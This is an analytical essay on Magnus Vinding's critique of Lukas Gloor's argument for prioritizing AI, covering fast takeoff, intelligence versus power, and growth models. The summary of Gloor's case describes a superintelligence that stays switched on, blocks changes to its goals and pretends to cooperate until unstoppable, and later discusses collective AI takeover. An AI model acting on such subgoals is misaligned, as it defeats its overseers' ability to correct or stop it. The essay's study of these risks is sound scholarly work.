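# Magnus Vinding's critique of fast AI takeoff and of making AI the top altruistic cause

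## The essay Vinding answered, and how his reply was received

The philosopher Magnus Vinding published *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a long essay, on his website on 18 September 2018. It replies to Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Gloor wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale. He argued that altruists who care about the long-run future should focus on how advanced AI turns out. Vinding thought the case for this was much weaker than it looked.

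The two men share most of their moral outlook. Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* makes reducing human and non-human suffering central to any plausible political ideal. Philosophers call this kind of view suffering-focused ethics. It gives special priority to reducing suffering, in some versions because no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. People who hold such views worry a good deal about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The usual example is a civilization that spreads through space and contains vast numbers of miserable minds.

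### The FOOM debate

Both essays use several terms from AI forecasting. Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a system vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. The explainer *Takeoff* distinguishes its speed from its date, since a late takeoff could still be sudden and an early one slow. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI. FOOM, or hard takeoff, is a narrower term for a very fast rise in the abilities of one AI system, in one place, caused by the system improving itself. Such a system might become a singleton, a single decision-making power that has no serious rival and can determine the course of the future.

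The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the FOOM dispute in blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and debated in person in 2011. The book that collects the exchange, under Hanson's and Yudkowsky's names, also contains a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala and a 2013 technical report on takeoff. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because a system that improves its own design also gets better at improving designs. Hanson, whose view is close to Vinding's, also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth a great deal at some point. But he thought the gains would come from many small innovations in many firms, which copy from one another and trade, so no project would leave the others far behind.

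### Gloor's argument

Gloor wrote his essay in November 2016, added a passage on DeepMind's game-playing programs in January 2018, and last updated it in August 2019. He starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and infers that the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future. Much of Vinding's reply depends on whether the rest of the essay keeps to this definition.

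Gloor argues that human-level AI could plausibly arrive this century. He cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers in which the median answers gave a 10 percent chance of it by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050 (the means were 2034 and 2072). He puts the chance that machines overtake human intelligence this century above 15 percent, on assumptions he calls highly conservative. If ordinary AI research stalls, he sees a second route in whole brain emulation, which would copy the computations of a human brain onto a computer. Once one emulated researcher worked, its owners could make a hundred copies and run them at high speed. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will never come therefore has to be confident that both routes will fail. This is a good argument against dismissing superintelligence outright, but it gives no reason to expect either route to succeed soon.

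There is also no reason to think that human intelligence is near the ceiling. Evolution selected for reproductive success in particular environments, under constraints such as a head small enough to pass through the birth canal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had found the best possible way to build a mind. Machines don't have these limits. Their signals travel millions of times faster than those in a brain, they can fill a warehouse, and engineers can edit and copy their software. Gloor compares intelligence to speed and sight, in which rockets long ago surpassed the falcon and the Hubble telescope surpassed the eagle.

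The step beyond human level could then be quick. Once AI systems contribute to AI research, each improved version can work on the next, until the process runs into physical limits or some other bottleneck. Such systems might need only great skill at AI science, not general intelligence. Gloor thinks we can't rule out that AI will go from below human level to vastly above it in well under a year. He grants that this would break with long-standing trends in human technology, but replies that those trends have broken before, when agriculture and the printing press began to speed up further invention.

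Gloor argues that greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals but does not change them. Unless its designers deliberately give it human values, a superintelligent system will be indifferent to human well-being. His example is a superintelligent spam filter that understands why people object to being killed but kills them anyway, because dead people send no spam. Following Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom, he adds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue the same few subgoals. It will try to become more capable, stay switched on, keep anyone from changing its goals, and gather resources. It may pretend to cooperate until no one can stop it. Because Earth holds only a tiny share of all resources, it will eventually expand into space.

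Gloor thinks a universe full of lifeless machinery would be far from the worst outcome, even though everyone on Earth would have died, because it would contain no suffering. Worse futures would contain sentient machines. An AI might use sentient workers, run simulations of evolution that repeat millions of years of animal pain, fill space with minds because someone told it that minds are good, or fight wars with other civilizations. Gloor compares this to factory farming, which multiplied the number of animals that people harm. He also expects a few rare scenarios to account for most of the future's expected suffering, just as a few very large wars account for most war deaths, so he wants altruists to consider how bad a scenario would be as well as how likely it is.

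Gloor's last step is to argue that most of what altruists achieve now will fade as societies change or collapse. Some institutions last longer, and he mentions the US Constitution and the way the League of Nations fed into the United Nations. But an AI that protects its own goals could last for millions or billions of years. He thinks it would be the most stable way imaginable to influence the future, and the one with the most at stake.

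Put this way, the case could still hold if AI arrived late or took off slowly, but it could hardly hold unless an AI, or a group of AIs, ended up in control and kept its goals. Otherwise, AI would be one influential technology among several, and its designers' choices would be diluted like everyone else's.

Gloor hedges more than his title suggests. He calls the arguments for an intelligence explosion speculative and thinks it possible that a takeoff would last several years or decades, though he adds that even ten or twenty years would leave governments little time to prepare. He also accepts that AI might be spread over several interacting systems. He leaves open whether altruists should try to influence AI through targeted or broader efforts. His tentative proposals include promoting suffering-focused ethics, opposition to speciesism (bias against other species), and concern for unfamiliar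 kinds of minds.

### Vinding's reply

Vinding quotes every paragraph in the body of Gloor's essay and comments under most of them. He opens by claiming that the essay's main argument is implausible and that altruists have not thought hard enough about opportunity cost, the good they forgo elsewhere by working on AI. He attributes some of the disagreement to facts and more of it to concepts. He considers most talk of superintelligence "conceptually confused", chiefly because people shift from using "intelligence" to mean cognitive skill to using it to mean the power to get things done. At the end, he sets out Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplies rough probabilities for them.

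The format makes Vinding's reply thorough but repetitive. Readers can check that he skipped nothing, but he asks what "intelligence" means in a given sentence so many times that the answers become hard to tell apart. He also often asks why one machine should be so much more capable than everyone else, and leaves Gloor to find a reason. That is fair enough where Gloor has offered none, but it is less satisfying as an account of how AI will develop, for which Vinding mostly relies on his earlier work.

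Vinding also noticed the essay's qualification that AI might be spread over several systems. He objected that a claim broad enough to include this hardly differs from advice to care about the long-term future, while the rest of the essay describes one system that takes over the world and serves one goal. This seems to be a fair reading of Gloor's pages on self-preservation, but less fair to the pages on takeoff, where Gloor does not rule out the slow scenario.

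Vinding and Gloor disagree less in practice than the titles of their essays imply. Vinding grants that AI poses many serious risks and that Gloor's scenario deserves some priority, perhaps significant priority. He agrees with nearly all of Gloor's proposals, but rejects the claim that this scenario should come before everything else.

Vinding had held these views for some time by 2018. His short book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), published three months before Gloor's essay, already argued that thinking clearly about the future of AI requires a clearer idea of intelligence. A revised edition followed in September 2024. Before writing his reply, he also started a bibliography, *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017). He explained that he started it because believers in a hard takeoff had full-length, widely publicized books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while sceptics tended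 to write their books about topics they thought more important and gave FOOM an essay or a few blog posts. The list opens with nearly forty items by Hanson and was last updated in November 2023. Vinding warns that he does not accept every argument on it, and that some of the writers listed only think a hard takeoff is less likely than the alternatives.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) supports his complaint. It found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously and systematically opposes the case for existential risk from AI, and named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Vinding's own view has changed little. In a later post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he still considers a sudden change unlikely, partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth.

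### Who responded

Few people answered the critique directly, and Gloor seems never to have published a reply. His current text differs slightly from the one Vinding quoted. It mentions that future minds might be happy as well as suffering, and it includes a sentence, missing from Vinding's quotation, that says humans, as the most intelligent animal, dominate the others whenever interests conflict. That sentence repeats the inference from intelligence to power that Vinding attacked, without defending it. Neither the acknowledgements nor the further reading mentions Vinding.

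The fullest direct response is in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a survey that sorts sceptical arguments by the mistake each supposedly makes. They take up several of Vinding's points, usually in a sentence or two. Vinding had argued that nobody has much incentive to build computers that repair themselves, and they reply that this may change as machines grow more sophisticated and develop drives of their own. They call it hyperbole when he compares the sudden arrival of a world-conquering spam filter to a Bugatti turning up in the Stone Age. He had also claimed that no single machine could overpower the whole of human-machine civilization, and they answer that a new system would be free of human limits such as fatigue. This misses his comparison, which was between one machine and billions of people who already have machines. They also cite Vinding's page for the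 remark that a takeoff of ten or twenty years would still be fast in practice, but Vinding was quoting Gloor. Their best point is a reply to his observation that computers have beaten humans at many tasks for decades. They note that a more general-purpose algorithm would be different from those earlier systems.

A more careful response to Vinding's thinking had appeared well before the critique, in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), which discusses Vinding's book and was written with funding from Gloor's institute. Sotala recognised the argument against a lone AI racing ahead from Hanson and J Storrs Hall, but thought Vinding's version was the most eloquent and compelling so far. In Sotala's summary, people achieve their goals with many kinds of tools, from brains and hands to culture and the division of labour, so an AI would have to match the abilities of a whole society before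 it could defeat one, and the easiest way to gain those abilities would be to trade with that society.

Sotala had two reservations. One concerned Vinding's argument that the economy runs on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that newcomers learn only by trial and error. Sotala replied that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, at which AI was improving fast. DeepMind's software had just made Google's already well-tuned data centres 15 percent more power-efficient, and he expected businesses to rebuild themselves around sensors and data until the old know-how no longer mattered. This objection has grown stronger, because language models can now hold meaningful conversations and learn from a few examples. In 2018 Vinding still listed both among the things computers could not do, and Sotala himself had cited a rule of thumb that a deep learning system needs ten million labelled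 examples to match human performance.

The other reservation is that AI could still be dangerous even if Vinding is right that no single AI can outdo society. AIs would then begin by trading with people. But a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one would rather hire another like itself and wait what feels like an hour than hire a person and wait what feels like a month and a half. As their numbers grow, the AIs may come to deal only with each other. Hall had imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade. Sotala called this a collective takeoff, and *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) kept it as one of several routes to catastrophe. Vinding's critique argues almost entirely against a single dominant machine and leaves this possibility largely unaddressed.

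In a comment on Sotala's review, Vadim Kosoy argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because communication and coordination take time and effort, so one AI might outdo humanity. Another commenter thought that slow manufacturing and transport would rule out a takeoff within minutes or days and might stretch it over several decades, but agreed that a slow, distributed takeoff could still get out of control.

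Brian Tomasik, another writer on suffering, does not seem to have commented on the critique either, though he had written about some of the same questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he replies to Bostrom's arguments for a hard takeoff and leaves open whether a rogue AI would bring more suffering than other futures. Gloor lists the essay as further reading. Doubts about FOOM were therefore also present inside the institute.

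At least one person in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has cited the two essays together as an example of an ongoing debate over how much AI safety work matters now. In July 2022 a user added Vinding's bibliography to the further reading on *AI risk skepticism* (2020), a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. This is modest attention for such a long essay, and there seems to have been no substantial discussion of it in 2025 or 2026.

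People have discussed the intelligence explosion a lot in those years, often in versions that depend less on a single runaway machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that speeds up research until a century of technological progress fits into a few years. It lists dangers such as AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space, both of which could happen with humans still in charge.

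## Whether greater cognitive ability means greater power

Vinding mainly objects that Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but doesn't keep to that definition. Most of Gloor's evidence is about cognitive ability, meaning skill at mental tasks such as calculation, planning or programming. He writes about the speed of signals in a computer, the biases in human judgement and the genius of the mathematician John von Neumann. A person's or society's ability to achieve goals also depends on tools, energy, institutions and culture. Vinding compares the shift between the two meanings to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

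Gloor's argument depends on the premises that machines will become more intelligent than people and that the most intelligent agents will shape the future. If intelligence means cognitive ability, the first premise is well supported, and Vinding accepts much of it, but the second needs separate evidence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the second premise is close to true by definition, but the first becomes doubtful, because a machine would have to outperform people who can use everything they have built. Gloor therefore has to show that greater cognitive ability leads to a greater ability to achieve goals.

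### Brains, hands and tools

Vinding asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, and their power plants would supply no more energy. He accepts that cleverer people might improve their machines more quickly, though only within physical limits. This is a good reason to expect a delay between a gain in cognitive ability and a gain in power, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be. The example also makes everyone cleverer at once, whereas Gloor worries about an agent that becomes cleverer than the rest. If only one country woke up with an IQ of 200, its cars would be no faster either, but it could threaten its neighbours over the next twenty years.

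Vinding makes a similar point about how humans came to dominate the planet. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human, but it has no technology. Humans also had dexterous hands, an upright walk and vocal cords, which together with their brains let them build up a culture. Vinding thinks losing any one of these would leave humanity almost helpless. In other species, longer teeth or stronger muscles often did more for survival than a better brain. Gloor himself notes that brains use a lot of energy and that evolution favours bigger ones only under strong pressure. Vinding asks why cognitive ability should be the best investment today if it so often wasn't in the past.

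These facts show that a big brain is not enough by itself. They are weaker evidence about AI because an AI, unlike a whale, could get existing people and machines to act for it, and many of them already take instructions over the internet.

Gloor's best answer is that his definition of intelligence was always broader than IQ. It includes rationality, so someone with a high IQ who is overconfident or lacks self-control may not count as very intelligent. He can also point out that humans, the most intelligent animals, dominate all the others. Vinding replies that rationality still happens inside one head or one computer. He would attribute human dominance to the whole set of human tools, so the example can't show how much of it came from the brain.

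Vinding (2017) had addressed some of the same points a year earlier in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, which answered a published exchange between Gloor and Tobias Baumann, another writer on reducing suffering. One of the two had argued that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of the tools around you. On this view, better tools would increase the advantage of whoever is cleverest, so a quick AI takeover would become more likely as technology advanced. Vinding replied that cognitive abilities are themselves tools, and that a more advanced society would also contain more capable rivals and more technology for an AI to master. He thought world GDP was a far better guide than IQ to what a randomly chosen person can achieve. The argument that tools amplify intelligence seems right for tools that anyone can use, such as software and rented computers, but it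 is weaker for tools that require other people's permission, such as an army or a power grid.

Vinding also thought von Neumann was a poor model for a conqueror and suggested looking at Putin or Trump instead. But winning people over and judging rivals are mental skills too, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly includes social skills. Vinding's argument is stronger for physical appearance and legal standing, which no amount of thinking can provide.

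A reader commenting on Vinding's later post *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* noted that Yudkowsky defines intelligence as something like the ability to achieve goals, but that his recent scenarios mostly rely on cognitive ability. In one, an AI manipulates someone into building a nanofactory with existing technology. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky is so confident that cognitive ability is sufficient for achieving goals that he doesn't always bother to distinguish the two. Vinding commented that people who expect an explosion see a much smaller gap between the two than he does. On this reading, Yudkowsky and probably Gloor are making an empirical assumption rather than a conceptual mistake. Vinding is right to make them state the assumption, but clarifying the definition of intelligence can't show that the assumption is false.

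*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018), published three weeks after Vinding's critique, draws almost the same distinction. Jebari and Lundborg use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has improved a great deal. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they expect machines to take a long time to overtake humans in it, and they think human organisations could keep control of AI. But machines would take a long time to cross that wider range only if their progress were slow. Techne also depends partly on access. Someone with a laptop and a bank account has much more of it than someone without them, and an AI's owners could quickly give it both.

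### The chess argument

Gloor used von Neumann to suggest that there is a lot of room above ordinary human ability. If brains of normal size differ this much, a machine the size of a warehouse might go much further. Vinding answered with chess, where the room above the best humans looks small compared with the range among humans. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, he put a beginner at about 800, Magnus Carlsen's peak at 2882 and perfect play at an estimated 3600. That puts Carlsen 2,082 points above the beginner but only 718 below perfect play. Computers also needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997.

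A beginner's chess rating is uncertain. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, lowered it to 300 for someone who has just started, while ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* gives about 1,000. Even with the higher figure, Carlsen's rating is more than twice as far from a beginner's as from that of perfect play.

It matters more what a gap of 718 points means at the board. If a player is d points behind an opponent, the Elo formula gives

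expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With d = 718, the power of ten is about 62, so the weaker player can expect about 1.6 percent of the points. Over a hundred games, Carlsen would get roughly three draws and lose the other ninety-seven. Vinding calls this distance small, and it is small next to the beginner's. But if the question is who would win a conflict, a gap of this size settles it.

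Chess also limits how far ahead anyone can get. A player who makes no losing mistakes will draw against any opponent, just as a child who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against a supercomputer. As players improve, they draw more often and the differences between their ratings shrink. By Vinding's own figures, DeepMind's program AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Under the Elo formula, that result corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points.

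The figure of 3600 is also uncertain. Lists that rank chess programs already rate the best engines at about 3600 or more, but engines earn those ratings mostly by playing other engines. *Efficient Thinking*, a paper on one small engine, states that its ratings are not calibrated to those of FIDE, the international chess federation, or CCRL, a well-known engine list. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from an engine's therefore gives only a rough estimate of the difference in their strength.

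Vinding concedes that chess is a limited game, but he thinks many other complex tasks probably follow the same pattern. He suggests that most people may be close to the maximum in abilities that evolution shaped strongly, such as dealing with other humans, but he offers no measurements for this. Research, business and war have no equivalent of a draw in chess, and someone who has solved one problem can go on to a harder one.

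Vinding's chess figures work better against the claim that all humans are close together in intelligence. His later essay quotes a version of that claim that puts chimps at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. Gloor's scale puts them at 350, 400 and 750, so Gloor had already allowed for a wide human range. Gloor could add that AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, became superhuman at the game in less than a day. Vinding fairly replies that this day of practice depended on decades of work on hardware and algorithms.

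### Humans and chimpanzees

Vinding thinks it is misleading to expect AI to stand in relation to humans as humans stand to chimps, as many people do. He accepts that humans are better than chimps at a wide range of mental tasks, though chimps have better working memory. But he attributes the enormous difference in what the two species can do to symbolic language and cumulative technology, which only humans have. Language lets people represent complex ideas and build on what others know, and cumulative technology lets them improve the tools they inherit. Vinding describes both as steps from zero to one. A species can acquire physics only once, for example, and after that it can only improve its physics. Neither step came soon after the ancestors of humans and chimps diverged. The first humans could probably have learned modern science if anyone had been there to teach them, so much of what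 humans can now do comes from culture.

Vinding argues persuasively that people would understand a more capable AI better than chimps understand human politics. People can already calculate limits on what any future mind could compute, and they know some economics and game theory that would apply to it. But someone can understand an opponent in general terms and still be unable to beat it. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen knows exactly what a chess engine's objective is, but he would still lose to it.

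The biological change that set humans apart was fairly modest: a brain about three times as large, and a greater capacity for language, social learning and cooperation. Yet it eventually opened a huge gap, so Vinding also needs a reason to think that no other change could open another. Saying that steps such as the invention of language can't be repeated doesn't provide one, because the next step would be a different one.

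Copying is a plausible candidate. When a scientist dies, most of her skill and intuition dies with her, because she could put only part of it into words. Developers can copy a trained AI completely and run as many copies as their computers allow. Vinding replied to Gloor that people have long been able to copy software and already exploit this. But in 2018 no software could do a researcher's job. Vinding's account of history gives some reason to expect a delay, since humans had language for many thousands of years before they had science. The delay could be much shorter for AIs, which would start with the science already written down.

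### Vinding's claims and the AI of 2026

Some of Vinding's doubts were about cognitive ability itself, and these have held up worst. Language models have since made his 2018 remarks about conversation and learning from a few examples out of date. ARC-AGI-2, a test in which each puzzle shows a few worked cases of an unfamiliar rule, gives a sense of how fast they improved at learning from examples. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

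Vinding also doubted that any system would suddenly gain all human cognitive abilities, and he expected machines to keep overtaking people at one task after another. Today's models did develop in stages, but a single model can now converse, write software and do advanced mathematics, so these skills have come together in one system more than he expected.

In *Consciousness*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding argues that an unconscious system could never meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires surpassing the best humans in practically every field. He says it would fall short in general wisdom, because a wise person can judge how much suffering matters, and a system that has never felt anything doesn't know what suffering is. It would also lack part of scientific creativity, because the science of the mind needs people who can report what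 their experiences are like.

If the AI systems behind recent results in mathematics are unconscious, which nobody knows for certain, then even outstanding mathematical creativity doesn't require consciousness. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. These results don't undermine Vinding's point about the science of the mind, because he limited it to the direct study of experience. His point about wisdom may also hold as a claim about what a system can know at first hand, but it has little to do with power. A model that has learned from the writing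 of conscious people can give moral advice or manipulate someone whether or not it feels anything.

The same proofs fit Vinding's distinction between cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is almost purely a feat of thinking, and it gave the AI no energy, money or territory. Mathematics can lead to power more directly in cryptography. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK was not yet in use. But an equally good attack on a system that protects bank accounts or software updates would, without any new factories or power plants, give a great deal of power to whoever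 controlled it, who might still be the people running the model.

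## Whether AI that improves AI would cause explosive growth

Vinding's main answer to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that machines have long helped to build better machines, and growth hasn't exploded. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his *Reflections on Intelligence*, takes its example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote about Intel in 2010. Intel designs its new chips on computers that contain its earlier ones. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations, and design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project, so Intel's products improve its ability to make products. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company grew, and Naam saw the same pattern at Google. He concluded that a feedback loop need not lead to runaway growth, because other forces slow it.

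Vinding then supposes that software progress is limited mainly by the number of people working on it, and that a million times as many agents suddenly start. He thinks they would soon run short of something else, such as chips or energy. Making more chips requires more mining, refining, transport and factory work, and there are limits to how fast these can go. No single person or company knows how to do more than a tiny part of this work. Vinding therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

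He also thinks much of this economy has little room to improve. In his critique, Vinding put the efficiency of most machines and energy technologies at 15 to 40 percent of the physical maximum, so engineers could double it only a couple of times. Electric motors and pumps already reach about 90 percent. But a limit on a motor's efficiency doesn't limit how many motors people can build, and computers are nowhere near their own limit. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computing power could double every two years for another 250 years before reaching physical limits. He also cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would require solar panels on all of Earth's land in under 350 years, when people would be using roughly 3,000 times as much energy as today. Growth does have to end, as Vinding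 argues, but an explosion could begin and finish long before it reached these limits.

Another weakness of the Intel example is that Intel's feedback loop was incomplete. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the FOOM debate, compares weak and strong feedback using personal savings. Someone with a steady salary who buys one bond paying $500 a year earns a bit more, but still at a constant rate. Feedback is strong only if their earnings keep raising what they can earn next. Intel's loop was stronger than the feedback from a single bond, but faster chips never made the engineers themselves think faster. Naam's example shows that computers can do part of the work without causing an explosion, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they did nearly all of it.

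### Copied researchers

In Gloor's most vivid argument for an explosion, a team of a hundred copied and sped-up brain emulations would do years of research in weeks. Their operators would periodically reset them to a rested state so that they could skip sleep. He thinks such a team could bridge whatever gap remained between existing AI and superintelligence.

Vinding doubts that anyone will manage to emulate a brain, since a scan might miss how the brain changes over time. Even Hanson, who wrote a book about an economy of emulations, expects that economy to double many times before emulations write software better than themselves. Vinding thinks a team of super-emulations could not have delivered the hardware that AlphaZero ran on anywhere near twice as fast, because they would hardly have mined the materials or assembled the machines much faster. He also thinks that skipping sleep wouldn't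 help much, because researchers' computers already run simulations overnight.

He also points out that emulations would use computing power that could otherwise run simulations and design software. If companies already use their computers well, the gain from switching to emulations might be small. This argument is reasonable for programs that companies can already choose between, but they can't yet choose to run a copied researcher, so their current choices don't show how valuable one would be.

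Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but AI companies can now copy models that do research, so the copied researcher Gloor described partly exists. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

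### How much faster would the work go?

Vinding's point about bottlenecks can be made exact. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Making half of a job ten times faster makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half becomes a million times faster, the whole job becomes just under twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

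In these terms, Vinding's claim about AlphaZero's hardware means that thinking accounted for less than about half of the time. He gives no figures, and the claim seems doubtful. A chip takes months to make and a factory takes a few years to build, whereas the hardware took decades to develop. Much of that time probably went to research, design and waiting for customers to pay for the next generation. But some of the research consisted of physical experiments, which clever researchers can't always speed up.

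If s is 26 percent, the share in Anthropic's estimate, even infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only about 1.35 times faster. This is only an illustration, since a share of the work that Claude led isn't the same as a share of the time. The maximum speedup rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work, to 10 times when s is 90 percent and 100 times when s is 99 percent, so even a small remainder of slow work matters a great deal. The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. If thinking took very little time, researchers might plan their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them.

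### When feedback becomes explosive

Amdahl's law leaves out feedback, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. A simple way to include it is to let A stand for the capability of AI and write

dA/dt = cA^p

Here c is a constant, and p determines how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth slows down. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. With A and c both starting at 1, the three cases look like this:

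| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The curves are nearly the same at first, which is one reason early data can't settle the dispute. Naam's description of Intel fits the first column, because the feedback is real but percentage growth slows. Gloor's explosion requires growth more like that in the last column, at least for a while. Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, so the infinite value only shows that the equation must stop being accurate before then.

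*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, discusses what might determine p. In one economic model, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The number λ, which is at most 1, is lower the more these researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher the faster new ideas get harder to find. Together they give p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, even without any new chips.

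This is the most direct challenge to Vinding's claim that the whole economy would have to grow explosively. Its weak point is that the model includes chips only as a way to run researchers. Real AI research also uses a lot of chips for experiments, and if chips are scarce, extra researchers may add little.

The paper's main finding, however, is that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than such equations suggest. Real feedback comes in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next one. The paper calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If p stays at 1.5 but A improves only once per unit of time, A is about 4.8 at time 2 instead of infinite. If each step takes half as long, A reaches about 8.8 by then. A can reach infinity only if the length of the steps approaches zero quickly enough.

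The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, some steps probably can't get much shorter. The paper estimates that changing the software around a model takes seconds, improving training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

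This supports Vinding's view that physical processes would restrain an explosion, but not his expectation that growth would continue much as before. If the generation time fell far and then stopped falling, progress would accelerate for a time, then continue exponentially at a much faster rate than before until it reached other limits. Even if AI research ran ten times faster than humans could manage alone, a decade of progress would take a year.

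### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth. Like Vinding, he points to bottlenecks and to ideas getting harder to find. He also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. He concludes that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Bostrom, fail to answer these doubts.

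CITP, a Princeton technology policy blog, had used chess in a similar way. If the speed at which a machine improves grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. According to the blog, though, nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in this respect.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a good reply to the argument from chess, though it isn't aimed at Thorstad. Because Elo ratings are logarithmic, steady gains in rating points mean exponential growth in a player's odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so linear progress on one test doesn't prove that returns are diminishing. This weakens one piece of evidence against an explosion but gives no reason to expect one. Thorstad is right that people who confidently predict an explosion need to provide evidence. His criticism has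 less force against Gloor, who claimed only that we can't rule an explosion out.

### The record of growth

Vinding also draws on economic history. In *The future of growth*, last updated in November 2022, he writes that the world economy grew by about 6 percent in 1965, but by only about 3 percent a year after it had doubled in size three more times. As far as he can tell, three doublings had always brought faster growth before then, apart from brief fluctuations. He thinks the growth rate may already have peaked, though he doesn't claim that this is the most likely possibility.

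In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) adds that most economists expect growth to keep slowing. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Vinding also criticises David Roodman's model, which predicted much faster growth. Nearly all the growth rates from 1600 to 1970 were towards the top of the model's range, and all those from 1980 to 2019 were towards the bottom.

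This decline in growth is good evidence that growth doesn't speed up automatically as technology improves, but weaker evidence about what would happen if companies could make AI researchers. For most of history, a richer world could feed more people, who then had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth had been roughly proportional to population over very long periods. The link between wealth and population weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore a similar link, because a company could turn money into more AI researchers. Vinding has replied that slower population growth explains only part of the decline in growth, and that making so many AI researchers would probably require explosive growth in hardware too.

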